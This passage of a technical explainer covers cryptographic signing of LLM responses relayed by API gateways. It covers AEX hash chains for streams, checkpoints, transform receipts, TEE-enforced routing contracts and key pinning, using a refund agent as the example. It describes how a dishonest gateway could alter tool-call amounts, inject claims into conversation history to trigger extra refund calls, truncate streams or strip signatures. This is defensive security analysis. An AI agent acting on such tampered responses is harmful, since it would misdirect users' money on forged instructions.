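In one example, the team had Claude Code fix a bug in Django, and their gateway changed a single line of the fix. The altered version would have let attackers plant code in web pages, but it still passed the project's tests. With sign-c running, the client found that the line did not match the signature and discarded the edit before the agent could apply it.

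Luo and colleagues also checked 694 honest responses from AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and sign-c rejected none of them. The true false-rejection rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. More importantly, the test covered only reordered fields and changes in spacing, on one open-source gateway, new-api. It didn't cover streams reassembled by a gateway or tool calls translated from one provider's format to another's. Translation is one of the main reasons people use gateways, so the false-rejection rate in ordinary use is unknown.

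### What a gateway could do with unsigned text

If the provider signs only the execution contract, a gateway can rewrite the rest of the response. An employee who approves refunds may read the model's explanation and only glance at the tool call. If the model wrote that the customer's story looked suspicious, the gateway could delete that sentence, and the signature would still verify because the 40-euro call is unchanged.

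Some applications act on the text directly. The shop could ask the model to answer "approve" or "reject" and have its software read that word. There would be no tool call to sign, so the gateway could replace one word with the other. For an application like this, the contract has to include the text.

Unsigned text can also affect later tool calls. An agent normally sends the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies, with each new request. If the gateway had added a claim that the shop still owed the customer 360 euros, the agent would send that claim back to the model as the model's own words. The model might then issue a second refund call. The provider would sign that call, and the request commitment would match because the shop did send the altered conversation.

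A provider could avoid choosing between these risks by signing two digests, one of the execution contract and one of the whole response. The shop's software would refuse any response in which the contract had changed. If only the whole-response digest failed to match, the software could still run the tool call, but show the text with a warning and leave it out of the next request.

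## How is a streamed response committed to?

Under the rules for a complete response, the provider has the whole answer before it signs anything. Many applications request a stream instead, so that text appears while the model is still writing. The client then has most of the answer, and may already be acting on it, before the provider has a complete response to sign.

In *A Standard Wire Format for Large Language Model Inference Streaming*, an unfinished proposal for an internet standard, Rosomakho and Pallagatti (2026) write that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others stream their responses as server-sent events. In this web format, a blank line ends each event. The network may split the bytes anywhere, but the client's software reassembles each event before reading it. The unit in AEX is the JSON object inside an event, which Guan calls a chunk.

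Suppose the refund call arrives in three chunks, and the amount happens to be split between the first two:

| Chunk | Piece of the arguments | Also in the chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `{"order":1842,"amount_eur":4` | The tool's name, `refund` |
| 2 | `0` | |
| 3 | `}` | The finish reason |

The agent joins the pieces and gets a refund of 40 euros.

### Why a signature on each chunk is not enough

If the provider signed each chunk separately, a gateway could change the refund to 400 euros by sending chunk 2 twice, or to 4 euros by leaving it out. Every signature would still verify, because the provider signed every chunk the shop received.

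The provider could fix this by signing more than the text. Comments in the source code of Keybase (2024), an encrypted messaging program, describe such a scheme. Each signature also covers a chunk number, which prevents reordering, and a nonce, which ties the chunk to one message. The last chunk must be shorter than the others, so the recipient can tell if the end is missing.

Signing each chunk separately works, but a long answer can have hundreds of chunks. In *Authenticating Streamed Data in the Presence of Random Packet Loss*, Golle and Modadugu (2001) rejected signing every packet because it took too much computing for both the sender and the receiver. That objection is weaker now that a signature takes well under a millisecond. Size is still a problem, because many chunks contain a single word and a signature would be several times longer.

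### Linking the pieces

The alternative is to link the pieces with hashes and sign only one of them. Golle and Modadugu credit the idea to Gennaro and Rohatgi, whose patent *How to sign digital streams* covers the easy case, in which the sender has the whole stream in advance, as with a film. The sender puts the hash of each block into the block before it and signs only the first. The recipient can then check every block on arrival by computing one hash. A model's provider can't do this because it sends each chunk before the next one exists.

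For live streams such as internet radio, Golle and Modadugu put the hash of each packet into later packets and signed the last one. That signature covers the last packet directly and all the earlier ones through the hashes. However, the recipient can't authenticate any packet until the signature arrives.

They also wanted listeners to be able to check the packets that arrived even if others were lost, so they stored each hash in two places, the next packet and one further along. That way, a short run of lost packets wouldn't break the link to the signature. In AEX, by contrast, a response with any piece missing, such as a refund call that has lost a digit, has to fail the check even if every remaining piece is genuine.

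### The hash chain in AEX

Guan cites Golle and Modadugu's work and applies the idea as follows:

```
chain_0 = SHA-256("AEX-STREAM-V1" ‖ sep ‖ r ‖ sep ‖ e)

H_i     = SHA-256("AEX-CHUNK-V1" ‖ sep ‖ i ‖ sep ‖ JCS(C_i))

chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i-1) ‖ sep ‖ H_i)

output commitment = chain_n
```

The chain starts from the request. The request commitment is r, and e is the optional second commitment to the request as the provider used it. Without a second commitment, e equals r.

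C_i is chunk i without its `attestation` field, and H_i is its digest. Chunk numbers start at 1 and take up eight bytes each. For each chunk, the provider hashes the previous chain value together with H_i. After the last chunk, n, it signs the final chain value and puts the signature in that chunk's `attestation` field. The signed statement also contains the number of chunks and a label marking the output as a stream.

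The client does the same calculation as the chunks arrive. Neither side has to store the stream for this, because each step needs only the latest chain value and the latest chunk.

The output commitment for a streamed response includes the request as well as the response. For a complete response, only the signature links the two. If the same three chunks answered a different complaint, the chain would start from a different chain_0 and end at a different value.

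### Three chunks, worked through

Call the request commitment Q, as before, and suppose nobody has changed the request. The provider and the client each compute:

```
chain_0 = SHA-256("AEX-STREAM-V1" ‖ sep ‖ Q ‖ sep ‖ Q)
chain_1 = SHA-256(chain_0 ‖ sep ‖ H_1)
chain_2 = SHA-256(chain_1 ‖ sep ‖ H_2)
chain_3 = SHA-256(chain_2 ‖ sep ‖ H_3)
```

The provider signs chain_3 and the count of three chunks. The table shows what the client finds if the gateway interferes.

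| What the gateway does | Refund the agent would assemble | What the client finds |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards everything | 40 euros | Its final value equals the signed chain_3 |
| Leaves out chunk 2 | 4 euros | Two chunks instead of three, and a different final value |
| Sends chunk 2 twice | 400 euros | Four chunks instead of three, and a different final value |
| Swaps chunks 1 and 2 | None, because the JSON is broken | The right number of chunks, but a different final value |
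| Stops after chunk 2 | None, because the closing bracket is missing | No final signature |
| Stops after chunk 2 and moves the signature there | None, for the same reason | Its final value is chain_2, but the provider signed chain_3 |

If the gateway leaves out chunk 2, the client counts the old chunk 3 as number 2. This changes that chunk's digest and everything computed from it. The chain would expose the gap even without chunk numbers, because each value depends on the one before it.

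The swap does no harm here because the agent can't parse the result. In ordinary text, a swap could change the meaning of an instruction, as when "mug" and "plate" are switched in "Refund the mug, not the plate".

As with a single digest, the gateway could recompute the chain for its altered stream but couldn't sign the final value.

### Checkpoints

A long answer may take a minute to arrive, and with only a final signature the client can't verify any of it until the end. AEX therefore lets the provider attach checkpoints to chunks mid-stream. A checkpoint is a signed statement of the chain value and the number of chunks so far. If both match the client's own calculation, the client has a verified prefix, meaning the provider began its answer to this request with exactly these chunks in this order.

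Chunks after the latest checkpoint are still unverified. If the provider signs a checkpoint at chunk 100 and the client has received 130 chunks, a gateway could have altered any of the last 30.

A verified prefix can also mislead. The model might write "We can refund the full amount" and then "once the customer has returned the mug". If the gateway stops the stream at a checkpoint between the two, the shop has a genuine text that omits the condition for the refund.

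### What the client concludes

For a stream, AEX's named results also show how much of the text the client could verify. These matter most:

| Result | What the client has | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| `verified_prefix` | A valid checkpoint, with the stream still running | Show the text up to the checkpoint as verified, and wait |
| `verified_complete` | A valid final signature that matches the request and every chunk | Pay |
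| `truncated_after_verified_prefix` | A valid checkpoint but no usable final signature | Keep the text up to the checkpoint, and don't pay |
| `truncated_without_terminal` | Some chunks, but no valid final signature | Treat all the text as unverified, and don't pay |
| `tampered` | A signature that fails, or one that doesn't match the chunks | Refuse the response and alert someone |

Both truncated results lead to the same decision about the money. But if a prefix was verified, a shop employee can still rely on the wording up to the last checkpoint, as long as they remember that it is incomplete. If no prefix was verified, the gateway could have written every word on the screen.

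Neither result shows what cut the stream. The gateway may have done it deliberately, but the provider's server could also have crashed, or the shop's connection could have dropped.

The client must not accept an unsigned end marker in place of the final signature. Many streams end with an event that contains only the word DONE, and AEX leaves this event out of the chain because it isn't a JSON object. A gateway could therefore stop the stream early and add the marker itself. Rosomakho and Pallagatti propose numbering every event and adding an explicit closing event, which would help software notice accidental gaps. But these fields are unsigned, so a dishonest gateway could remove some events, renumber the rest and still send the closing event.

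### When an agent may act

People have made the same mistake with encrypted files. ImperialViolet's *Encrypting streams* (2014) explains that OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting files, puts a single integrity check at the end of the data. Ideally, software would decrypt to a temporary file and wait for the check, but some people recommended commands that fed the decrypted data straight into a program for unpacking archives. That program could write an attacker's files to disk before the check failed.

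Under a rule from Wang and Tian that suits agents, an application may show text as it arrives, but it should hold back any irreversible action that depends on the complete response until the final check succeeds. In their system, an encrypted channel authenticates each piece on arrival, but the client still has to wait because whoever carries the messages can drop the later pieces.

For the refund, the shop's software would work like this:

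1. It shows the model's explanation on the employee's screen as it arrives, marked as provisional.
2. It collects the pieces of the tool call without running it.
3. When the last chunk arrives, it verifies the final signature and compares the request commitment, the chain value and the number of chunks with its own.
4. If everything matches, it pays 40 euros.

If the gateway sent chunk 2 twice, the software would be holding a call for 400 euros at step 3. The check would fail before any money left the account. The software should then withdraw the provisional text, since the gateway may have altered that too.

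If the stream stopped early, the shop could safely ask again with a fresh nonce, as long as its agent had not already paid the refund. If the agent had paid before the stream ended, the model might approve the refund again on the retry, and the customer would receive 80 euros even though both responses could be genuine.

A checkpoint after the closing bracket of the tool call would show that the amount was right, but the shop should still wait for the rest of the response. The model might issue a second call that puts the order on hold for review, or the provider's safety system might stop the response partway through. Rosomakho and Pallagatti's format would record the safety stop as the reason the response ended. A gateway that cut the stream after the checkpoint would hide the second call or the safety stop from the shop.

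Waiting for the final signature adds little delay if the agent normally runs its tools after the response has finished, because the signature comes with the last chunk. Some agents save time by starting each tool as soon as its arguments are complete. They could keep doing so for lookups inside the shop's own systems, such as checking whether order 1842 exists. A request to an outside website is riskier, even if it only reads a page, because a gateway could have put private data into the address.

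Rosomakho and Pallagatti also recommend that software ask the user before it runs a tool with side effects. If the shop does this, it should verify the response before asking the employee. Otherwise the employee may be approving the 400 euros that the gateway put in the response.

### The same words in different chunks

The chain depends on where one chunk ends and the next begins. If the gateway merges chunks 1 and 2 into `{"order":1842,"amount_eur":40`, the agent still assembles a refund of 40 euros. But the client now hashes two chunks instead of three, so its final chain value doesn't match chain_3. The check also fails if the gateway splits a chunk.

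Gateways have ordinary reasons to do this. A filter that removes phone numbers may have to hold back several chunks, because a number can span more than one. Translating between formats is harder to avoid. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each put the generated text in a different place in their JSON, so a gateway that converts one format into another has to rebuild every chunk.

Complete replies have a similar problem. The gateway NanoGPT normally rebuilds them, so their bytes differ from those the signed receipt covers. A client can ask for an exact copy, but then it doesn't get the price information that NanoGPT usually adds.

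Other ways of hashing a stream tolerate different changes. Phala's documentation describes a receipt with one hash over the exact bytes of the whole stream in order, so rebuilding the stream would also invalidate it. Neither Wang and Tian's digest nor AEX's is affected by how the network divides the data into packets. Luo and colleagues' canonical form is meant to go further and give the same tool call however a gateway has divided it, but this hasn't been tested.

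A provider could treat text in the same way, by joining all the pieces and hashing the result. Merging or splitting chunks would then not change the hash, and a checkpoint could count characters instead of chunks. But the provider and the client would have to agree on exactly which fields to join for every format that a gateway might translate into.

Guan instead treats any change to the chunks as an edit, which the gateway must declare in a signed receipt. AEX forbids checkpoints in such a stream, because a signature over the provider's first 100 chunks can't be matched to a stream that the gateway has divided differently. The client can still show the text as it arrives, but can't verify any of it before the final signature.

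## What does the gateway sign when it forwards, reroutes or edits?

If a gateway merges chunks, removes a phone number or adds an instruction, the message no longer matches the provider's commitment, even when the client asked for the change. The gateway then has to account for the difference under its own signature. How far the client can rely on that account depends on what the gateway signs and how much of it the client can check.

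### Signing the signature, or only the content

Suppose the provider has signed Q and D40, the commitments to the shop's request and to the 40-euro response, and the gateway forwards the response unchanged. It can add its own signature in either of these ways:

```
independent signature:   G = Sign_gateway(Q, D40, notes)

countersignature:        G = Sign_gateway(Q, D40, P, notes)
```

P is the provider's signature, and the notes are whatever the gateway wants to record.

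The independent signature shows only that the gateway committed to the same content as the provider. The gateway could have signed before the provider did, or without receiving P. If P later goes missing, G still verifies, and the gateway's operator can claim that the provider never signed.

The gateway needs P to compute the countersignature G, so a valid G shows that P already existed and that the gateway had it. If another intermediary removes P on the way to the shop, the shop will notice because it can no longer check G either.

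A careless gateway could countersign an invalid provider signature, so the shop still has to verify P for itself.

Even the designers of a standard can miss this difference. COSE is a standard for signing and encrypting data in CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON and made for small devices. Schaad's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)* compares a countersignature to the stamp of a notary who has watched somebody sign a document. But in COSE's original version, a countersignature on a message with a single signer didn't cover that signer's signature, so it was just an independent signature over the same content. The current version includes the signer's signature in the data that the countersigner signs.

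COSE has a full and an abbreviated form of countersignature. The full form can name its own key and algorithm, and another party can countersign it in turn, which would suit a request that crosses several gateways. The abbreviated form is just the signature, and the recipient has to know from the context whose it is.

Schaad also warns about countersigning encrypted data, because someone can construct a message that decrypts to different texts with different keys. A gateway that forwards such a message without reading it can vouch for the encrypted bytes, but not for what the shop will read.

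### What a gateway can add

The provider has information only about its own part of the exchange, but the gateway can record in its notes which other providers it tried, what it will charge and what it changed.

| The gateway records | Why the shop might want it | What the shop can check for itself |
|---|---|---|
| When the response arrived | To date the provider's signature | Only whether the time roughly fits its own clock |
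| The provider and model it chose | To see whether the gateway followed the shop's instructions | The provider, if the provider signed |
| Failed attempts | To see why the gateway switched providers | Almost nothing |
| The price | To check the bill | The arithmetic, if it has the token counts and agreed rates |
| Its changes to the message | To decide which changes to accept | Whether the digests fit together |

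The arrival time is useful because a provider can put any time it likes in its own statement. A gateway's countersignature that includes a time shows that the provider's signature existed by then, if the gateway's clock is right and its operator is honest. Notaries usually add a date for the same reason, but COSE had no standard field for one when Schaad wrote.

Most entries in the table are the gateway's own claims. Signing them makes it hard for the gateway to deny making them later, but the signature will verify whether or not the claims are true.

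### How web and email relays handle changes

*HTTP Message Signatures* (2024) by Backman, Richer and Sporny, the web's standard, lets the signer choose which parts of a message to cover, so a proxy can change the other parts without invalidating the signature. A signature on a response can also cover parts of the request that prompted it. If a proxy has to change a covered part, the original signature stops verifying. The proxy can then sign the new version, as in http.dev's example, where the proxy's signature also covers the client's original signature.

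The recipient now can't verify the original signature, because it doesn't have the original message. A review comment on a draft of the standard describes this as a proxy knowingly damaging the message. The recipient has to trust the proxy's claim that the signature was valid when the message reached the proxy.

Email operators have tried a similar arrangement on a large scale. Mailing lists often add a footer or a subject-line tag, which breaks the sender's DKIM signature. *The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (Andersen, Long et al., 2019) lets each relay sign a record of whether the message passed authentication checks on arrival. The final recipient can verify the chain of records and, if the sender's signature is now broken, see whether a relay reported it as valid before the message changed.

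ARC's signatures worked, but recipients didn't know which relays to trust. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) reports that ARC was useful inside single organisations and data centres, where the operator already trusted every server. On the open internet, recipients needed to know each relay's reputation, and ten years of attempts to build a reputation system failed. Recipients instead used lists of approved relays, which couldn't keep up with the number of forwarders and gave attackers a reason to break into the approved ones. ARC also records which relays handled a message, but not what they changed.

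Adams and Levine want to retire ARC, but others disagree. In January a participant signing as Seth called ARC "clearly in use and valuable" and argued that only a successor should replace it. Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026) reports that on 14 November the chair of the responsible working group proposed dropping the retirement plan for now, with comments open until the end of the month. According to Touil's *IETF Puts ARC Retirement on Hold Until DKIM2 Is Finished* (2026), the plan would wait for DKIM2, the proposed new version of DKIM.

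The problem with approved lists is less serious for an AI client, which usually deals with one gateway or a few and can list them by name. The problem returns when requests cross several gateways in a row, because the client chose only the nearest one. ARC's lack of information about changes would matter more, since the shop wants to treat a missing phone number differently from a new refund amount.

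The IETF, which develops internet standards, addresses this gap in the November draft of *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, which requires a system that alters a message to give details of its changes. Clayton (2026), in *DKIM2 Signatures*, explains that a recipient can use these details to undo the changes and then verify the original signature.

### Edits to the request

AEX uses transform receipts. Each receipt names its signer and contains separate commitments to the message before and after the change. It does not contain the change itself, though in Guan's examples it includes a label for the kind of change.

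Suppose the shop has asked its gateway to add the current refund policy to every request. The shop's request has the commitment Q, and the longer version has Q′. The gateway signs a request-transform receipt that links Q to Q′ and sends it to the provider along with the longer request. Guan wants receipts to travel over a trusted channel between the gateway and the provider, not as part of the ordinary request, so that a provider doesn't repeat claims from an unknown source.

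The provider then signs a final statement that contains Q, Q′, the receipt and the output commitment, so on the request side the gateway signs before the provider. If a second gateway made another change, its receipt would have to start from Q′. The last receipt in the chain must end at the request the provider used.

The shop finds its own Q in the final statement, but this is weaker evidence than it was without the edit, because the provider never saw the shop's original request and can only copy Q from the gateway's receipt. A dishonest gateway could replace the complaint about a mug with one about a whole dinner service and sign a receipt linking the real request to the invented one. The signatures would verify, and the shop would learn that this gateway had changed its request, but not how.

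If the shop knows the exact text that the gateway adds, it can check the edit by making the same change to its own copy and computing Q′ itself. This works because AEX requires every commitment in the chain to use the same nonce and the same choice of covered fields. If the result differs from the signed Q′, the gateway did something else as well. An operator who wants customers to trust its edits could make this check easy by publishing the added text word for word, with a version number in the label.

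### A stream merged into one response

When the gateway changes the response, AEX adds an origin-output receipt, in which the provider signs a commitment to its original response. The gateway then signs an output-transform receipt, which links that commitment to one for the version it delivers.

Suppose the shop wants a complete response but its gateway always asks providers for a stream. The refund call reaches the gateway in the same three chunks as before, and the gateway assembles them into one JSON object. The gateway has also changed the request, because it had to turn on the `stream` setting in OpenAI's format. Assume the shop left this setting out of its request commitment, so everybody still computes Q. Otherwise the gateway would need a request-transform receipt too.

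The shop receives the object along with these signed statements:

```
Origin-output receipt, signed by the provider
    request Q
    output: stream, chain_3

Output-transform receipt, signed by the gateway
    request Q
    from: stream, chain_3
    to:   non_stream, D40
    policy: buffer-and-collapse/v1

Final statement, signed by the gateway
    request Q
    output: non_stream, D40
    both receipts above
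```

The provider has to issue the origin-output receipt specially. The gateway can't make one from the provider's ordinary final signature because the two have different purpose tags.

The shop computes Q from its request and D40 from the object it received, and compares both with the final statement. It verifies all three signatures and checks that it trusts each signer. It also checks that the receipts belong to the same request and link together, with the gateway's receipt starting from the provider's chain_3 and ending at D40. The commitment type, `stream` or `non_stream`, must also match at each link, because AEX computes the two types by different rules.

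The shop can't compute chain_3, because it never received the chunks. A dishonest gateway can take advantage of this:

| What happens | What the shop finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway merges the chunks correctly | Everything matches | It pays 40 euros |
| Another intermediary changes 40 to 400 after the gateway has signed | The object no longer matches the signed D40 | It refuses |
| The gateway attaches the provider's receipt for another customer's request | The receipt doesn't contain Q | It refuses |
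| The gateway writes 400 in the merged object and signs a receipt from chain_3 to D400 | Everything matches | It pays 400 euros |

In the last row, the provider signed a response containing 40 euros and the gateway signed a false statement about it, which AEX's checks cannot detect. The shop does have the gateway's signed claim that it only collected and joined the chunks. Anyone who later obtains the original chunks, for instance from the provider's log, can recompute chain_3 and show that the claim was false, but the money will already have gone.

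The shop could avoid this by asking for the original stream whenever money is involved. It would be better for the provider to add a digest of the execution contract to its receipt. The shop could compute the same digest from the refund call in the merged object, so the gateway could redact or reformat the text but not change the amount. AEX has no such field. The digest would also need a canonical form that gives the same result for a stream and a complete response. Luo and colleagues intend theirs to do this but have not tested it.

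### Why an edited stream has no checkpoints

AEX forbids checkpoints in an edited stream because the client can't match the provider's chunks to the ones it receives. The text may also differ. If the gateway removed a customer's address from chunk 60, and the shop marked everything up to a checkpoint at chunk 100 as verified, the shop would have marked the gateway's edit as verified too.

To solve this, the gateway would have to sign a link between each part of the original and the matching part of the edited stream. Guan leaves this out of the first version because it would greatly complicate both the protocol and the client's software. The edited stream gets a single verdict at the end, when the final statement and the receipts arrive. If checkpoints and output-transform receipts appear in the same stream, the client reports tampering.

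AEX also forbids transform receipts that start from a checkpoint. Otherwise a gateway could take the checkpoint after "We can refund the full amount", leave out the condition that the customer must first return the mug, and present the fragment as an edited version of the provider's whole answer.

### Changes that are honest but harmful

A gateway can also do damage with an edit it describes truthfully. It might delete the model's remark that the customer's story looked suspicious and sign a receipt that correctly labels the change as a redaction. The shop would have no way to read the missing sentence. Guan states that AEX does not prove an accepted change to be "semantically correct, reasonable, or minimal".

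People working on DKIM2 discussed the same problem in 2025 in the mailing-list thread *Malicious Modification*. One participant imagined subscribing to a political party's emails, replacing the donation links and forwarding the messages to victims with every change properly signed. Another agreed that this was possible. The defence would be that recipients can see from the record who replaced the links and learn to distrust that relay rather than the party.

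Alessandro Vesely asked whether software could use the recorded changes to tell which were malicious. Someone replied in the same thread by asking how it could, unless everyone adopted RFC 3514, a 2003 April Fools' standard that has attackers mark their own traffic as malicious.

Software can check edits to tool calls more easily than edits to prose. It can't judge whether a rewritten paragraph is fair, but it can enforce a rule that no amount in a refund call may change, as long as it can see the original amount. DKIM2's approach would make that amount available. If an AI gateway recorded its edits in enough detail to undo them, the shop could restore the provider's version, compute D40 and verify the provider's signature directly, so it would depend much less on the gateway's honesty.

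This would suit added footers, merged chunks and perhaps translation between formats. It can't work for redaction, because a record that lets the shop undo the edit would reveal the phone number. Even AEX's receipts may reveal something as short as a phone number, since a shop that knew the rest of the text could try different numbers until the text's digest matched the one the provider signed.

### A contract for rerouting

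When a gateway reroutes a request, the shop wants to know whether the gateway was allowed to use the provider it chose, even if the response is exactly what that provider sent. Wang and Tian propose that the client state its conditions in advance, in a contract that software can enforce.

The contract describes routes. A route is a provider, a model, an account with that provider, and the web address to contact. The contract has five parts:

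`C = (R₀, R, F, k, H(Π))`

R is the set of permitted routes, and R₀ is the subset the gateway may try first. F lists the permitted fallbacks, each with the kinds of failure that allow it. The gateway may make at most k attempts, and H(Π) is a digest of the agreed price list, Π.

The gateway's operator signs a policy with the same parts, since it may not want to offer every route to every customer. The software enforces only what both documents allow. For example:

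| | The shop's contract | The operator's policy | What applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes to try first | A | A, C | A |
| Permitted routes | A, B | A, B, C | A, B |
| When to fall back from A to B | Timeout | Timeout, overload | Timeout |
| Maximum attempts | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Price list | Π | Π | Π |

If the two documents have no first route in common, or refer to different price lists, the software refuses the request before it contacts any provider. If they share a first route but have no fallbacks in common, the software can use that route but can't switch to another. Combining the documents can only narrow the shop's permissions, so an operator can't use its own policy to add a provider that the shop didn't list.

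### Provider B, but only after A fails

Wang and Tian illustrate the contract with a client that wants provider A and will accept B only after a failure that makes another attempt sensible, such as a timeout. The client would judge these cases as follows:

| What the gateway did | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | Accept | A is a permitted first route |
| A timed out, then B succeeded | Accept | A timeout permits the fallback |
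| B succeeded without an attempt at A | Reject | B is not a permitted first route |
| A failed for good, then B succeeded | Reject | This kind of failure doesn't permit the fallback |
| A timed out, then B succeeded at a different address | Reject | The contract doesn't permit that address |

A simple list of approved providers would allow the first four cases, because they all use A and B. The contract also controls the order of providers, so a gateway can't skip A just because B is cheaper.

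The operator can still make A fail, because it controls the network around the software and could hold back traffic to A until the attempt timed out. The software would then switch to B and correctly record a timeout, and the client would accept the result. Wang and Tian acknowledge that delays can trigger a fallback, but only one that the contract permits. A shop should therefore list B only if it would accept B's answer every time.

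The software may switch from A to B only before the client has received anything. If A fails halfway through a sentence, the request ends there without a valid final record. The shop has to start again, but it never gets the first half of a tool call from A and the second half from B.

### The program that enforces the contract

An ordinary gateway could ignore the contract and sign a false account of what it did. Wang and Tian therefore divide the gateway in two. The operator's ordinary servers handle accounts, limits and storage, but they receive only encrypted messages. A separate program inside a TEE, the runtime, decrypts the request, applies the contract and contacts the provider.

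The shop decides in advance which versions of this program it trusts, and stores their hashes. The operator publishes a signed list of the versions it runs, but can't add to the shop's list. At the start of a session, the shop sends a fresh random value. The hardware returns a signed statement that links this value, the hash of the running program, a key for encrypting the shop's messages, and the key the runtime will sign with. The shop sends its request only after checking all of this.

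The runtime receives routes and prices as data, separately from the program. The operator can change a price without changing the program's hash, so the shop doesn't have to approve a new version.

The keys to the provider accounts bypass the operator's ordinary servers in the same way, so a thief who broke into those servers would not find them. Each account's owner encrypts its key so that only the runtime can read it. The runtime keeps the key in memory, so the owner has to upload it again after a restart.

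### The signed close-out

When the response is complete, the runtime signs a record that Wang and Tian call the close-out. It contains digests of the request, the contract, the operator's policy and the price list. It also contains every attempt and its outcome, the token counts that the provider reported, the expected charge, and the length and digest of the response. It does not contain the text itself, though the digests and token counts can still reveal something about the exchange.

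The shop verifies the signature with the key from the start of the session. It recomputes what the contract and the policy jointly allow, and checks that the recorded attempts stay within it. It then compares the response's digest and length with its own. Finally, it marks the request as finished so that a copy of the close-out can't confirm it again.

The shop also recomputes the charge:

`charge = (λ_i × (n_i − n_c) + λ_c × n_c + λ_o × n_o) / 1,000,000`

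Here n_i is the number of input tokens, n_c is how many of those the provider had cached from earlier requests, and n_o is the number of output tokens. Each λ is the price of a million tokens of that kind. If the refund request used 2,000 input tokens, 500 of them cached, and 100 output tokens, at 2 euros per million for uncached input, 50 cents for cached input and 8 euros for output, the charge would be 0.405 cents. The runtime takes the counts from the provider and can't check whether they are correct.

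In a test on Amazon's cloud, the system completed 30 streaming requests to a real provider, and the client accepted every close-out. But each of those contracts had only one route. Wang and Tian tested fallbacks against their own servers, which failed on command. When they removed the failed attempt at the first provider from a record and kept the second provider's answer, the client rejected the record. They did not show how well the runtime distinguishes real providers' failures that permit a fallback from those that don't.

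### When only the gateway signs

The provider signs nothing in this design, so a gateway can adopt it without the provider's cooperation. The runtime identifies the provider through TLS and signs for what it received. This gives the shop much of the protection it wanted from a provider's signature. If the operator's ordinary servers change 40 to 400, the encrypted message fails its check. The only program that can read the message is one the shop has already approved.

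But the shop no longer has any commitment from the provider. If the amount turns out to be 400, the provider can deny having sent it, and the close-out shows only what the runtime reported. A recording of the runtime's connection to the provider wouldn't prove to an arbitrator what the provider sent. TLS protects the data with keys that both ends share, so either end could have produced the recording, as with a message authentication code.

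All the evidence also depends on one program and the hardware it runs on. An attacker who broke the TEE, or found a serious bug in the runtime, could sign for a response that no provider sent. If the provider signed too, the same attacker could still withhold a response but not forge one.

The close-out covers the response as the runtime delivered it, after any conversion from the provider's format, so the shop can't detect a conversion error by comparing digests. It has to trust the program's code, just as it has to trust the gateway that signs an AEX receipt, but unlike the gateway, the code is something somebody can inspect in advance.

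Other gateways use the same kind of hardware. Wang and Tian describe OpenGradient's TEE Gateway, which converts requests for several providers, signs the responses and handles payment inside the protected program. Portcullis, a privacy gateway from 2025, protects selected parts of a request before it goes to an outside model.

Guan suggests that a TEE could also produce AEX signatures, which would help with the merged stream. If the program that joined the chunks ran inside a TEE and the shop had approved its code, the label `buffer-and-collapse/v1` would refer to code the shop could inspect. A provider's receipt for chain_3 would still show what the provider sent, and the operator could no longer write 400 into the merged object without breaking into the hardware or finding a flaw in the program.

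## How does a client find the right key and notice a missing signature?

Every check described so far works only if the client has the provider's public key and expects a signature. Without breaking any cryptography, a gateway can delete the provider's signature if the client doesn't expect one, or replace it with its own if the client doesn't know the provider's key.

### Deleting the signature

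Suppose the gateway changes the refund from 40 to 400 euros and deletes the `attestation` field. The response then looks just like those the shop received before the provider started signing. If the shop's software accepts unsigned responses because some providers don't sign, the shop pays 400 euros. If anyone asks, the gateway's operator can claim that this provider never signs.

AEX's `required` flag asks for an error instead of an unsigned answer, and Guan describes it as a control against silent downgrade. The flag works with an honest service that doesn't support signing, but it doesn't stop a dishonest gateway. It is in the request's `attestation` field, and the request commitment covers only two other items there, the nonce and the choice of fields. The gateway can delete the whole `attestation` field, get a genuine unsigned response from the provider and then change the amount. The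 shop's own software therefore also has to refuse unsigned responses.

A small programming mistake can break this rule. *llm_sign* has a function for clients that use both signing and non-signing providers. It returns `True` if the signature is valid, `False` if it is invalid and `None` if there is no signature. A program that refused a response only on `False` would accept an unsigned one and pay the 400 euros.

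The remedy is pinning, in which the client stores in advance which key a provider uses and that the provider always signs. The client then treats a missing signature as a failure. The hard part is getting this information to the client without letting the gateway change it.

### A valid signature from the wrong key

The gateway could sign the 400-euro version with its own key and label that key as the provider's, as the forger does in NIST's example. Flores writes that a signed object that specifies its own authority "proves only self-consistency". The client should therefore look up the key of the provider it meant to use, whatever name the response contains.

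The client can't ask the gateway for the key either. Luo and colleagues point out that the gateway controls that path and could substitute its own key there too. The client can instead download the key directly from the provider's website, because TLS verifies that it has reached the provider's domain. The key is in a public file, so the shop doesn't need an account with the provider to download it.

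*HTTP Signature Keys* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026), a proposed web standard, addresses a similar problem for signed requests. It defines a header that gives a server the client's public key or a reference to it. The draft doesn't distribute keys for signed responses. Its new response headers only tell clients which kinds of key and signature a server accepts, report errors and help with caching. In August the IETF's HTTP working group had an open call on whether to adopt the draft.

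One of its warnings does apply to responses. If a message identifies its key in an unsigned field, an attacker can copy the signer's public key to another domain and change the field to point there, so that the signature still verifies but under the attacker's name. *llm_sign* and Flores both prevent this by including the key's identifier in the signed data.

### A key list on the provider's domain

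AEX has each signer publish its public keys at a fixed address on its own domain, such as:

`https://api.provider.example/.well-known/aex-keys.json`

Each signed statement names its signer and gives the key's ID. The client downloads the signer's list of keys, finds the key with that ID and verifies the signature. It can keep the list for later responses.

A client can download a valid key list from a signer it shouldn't trust, because a gateway can publish one on its own domain. Guan requires the client to decide separately which signers it trusts. The client might keep a list of trusted signers, or accept only a signer whose domain matches the address it sends requests to. The second rule works for a direct connection, but a shop that uses a gateway sends its requests to the gateway's address, so the rule would accept the gateway's signature on the 400-euro refund. Such a shop should keep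 a list of trusted signers that includes the provider by name.

The client also needs the gateway's key to check transform receipts or countersignatures, and Guan applies the same rules to every signer. The shop can easily find the key of the gateway it chose, since it already connects to that gateway's domain, but finding the keys of any gateways behind it is harder.

AEX doesn't let the provider declare in its key list that it signs every response. The shop has to learn that elsewhere, for instance from the provider's documentation, and configure its software accordingly. Guan says that the details of key discovery still need standardising, and such a declaration would be a useful addition.

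An attacker can also abuse the lookup by inventing a new key ID for every response, which makes the client download the list each time. Guan recommends limiting these downloads for each signer. Hardt and Meunier's design sets the limit at one a minute.

### Keys shipped with the software

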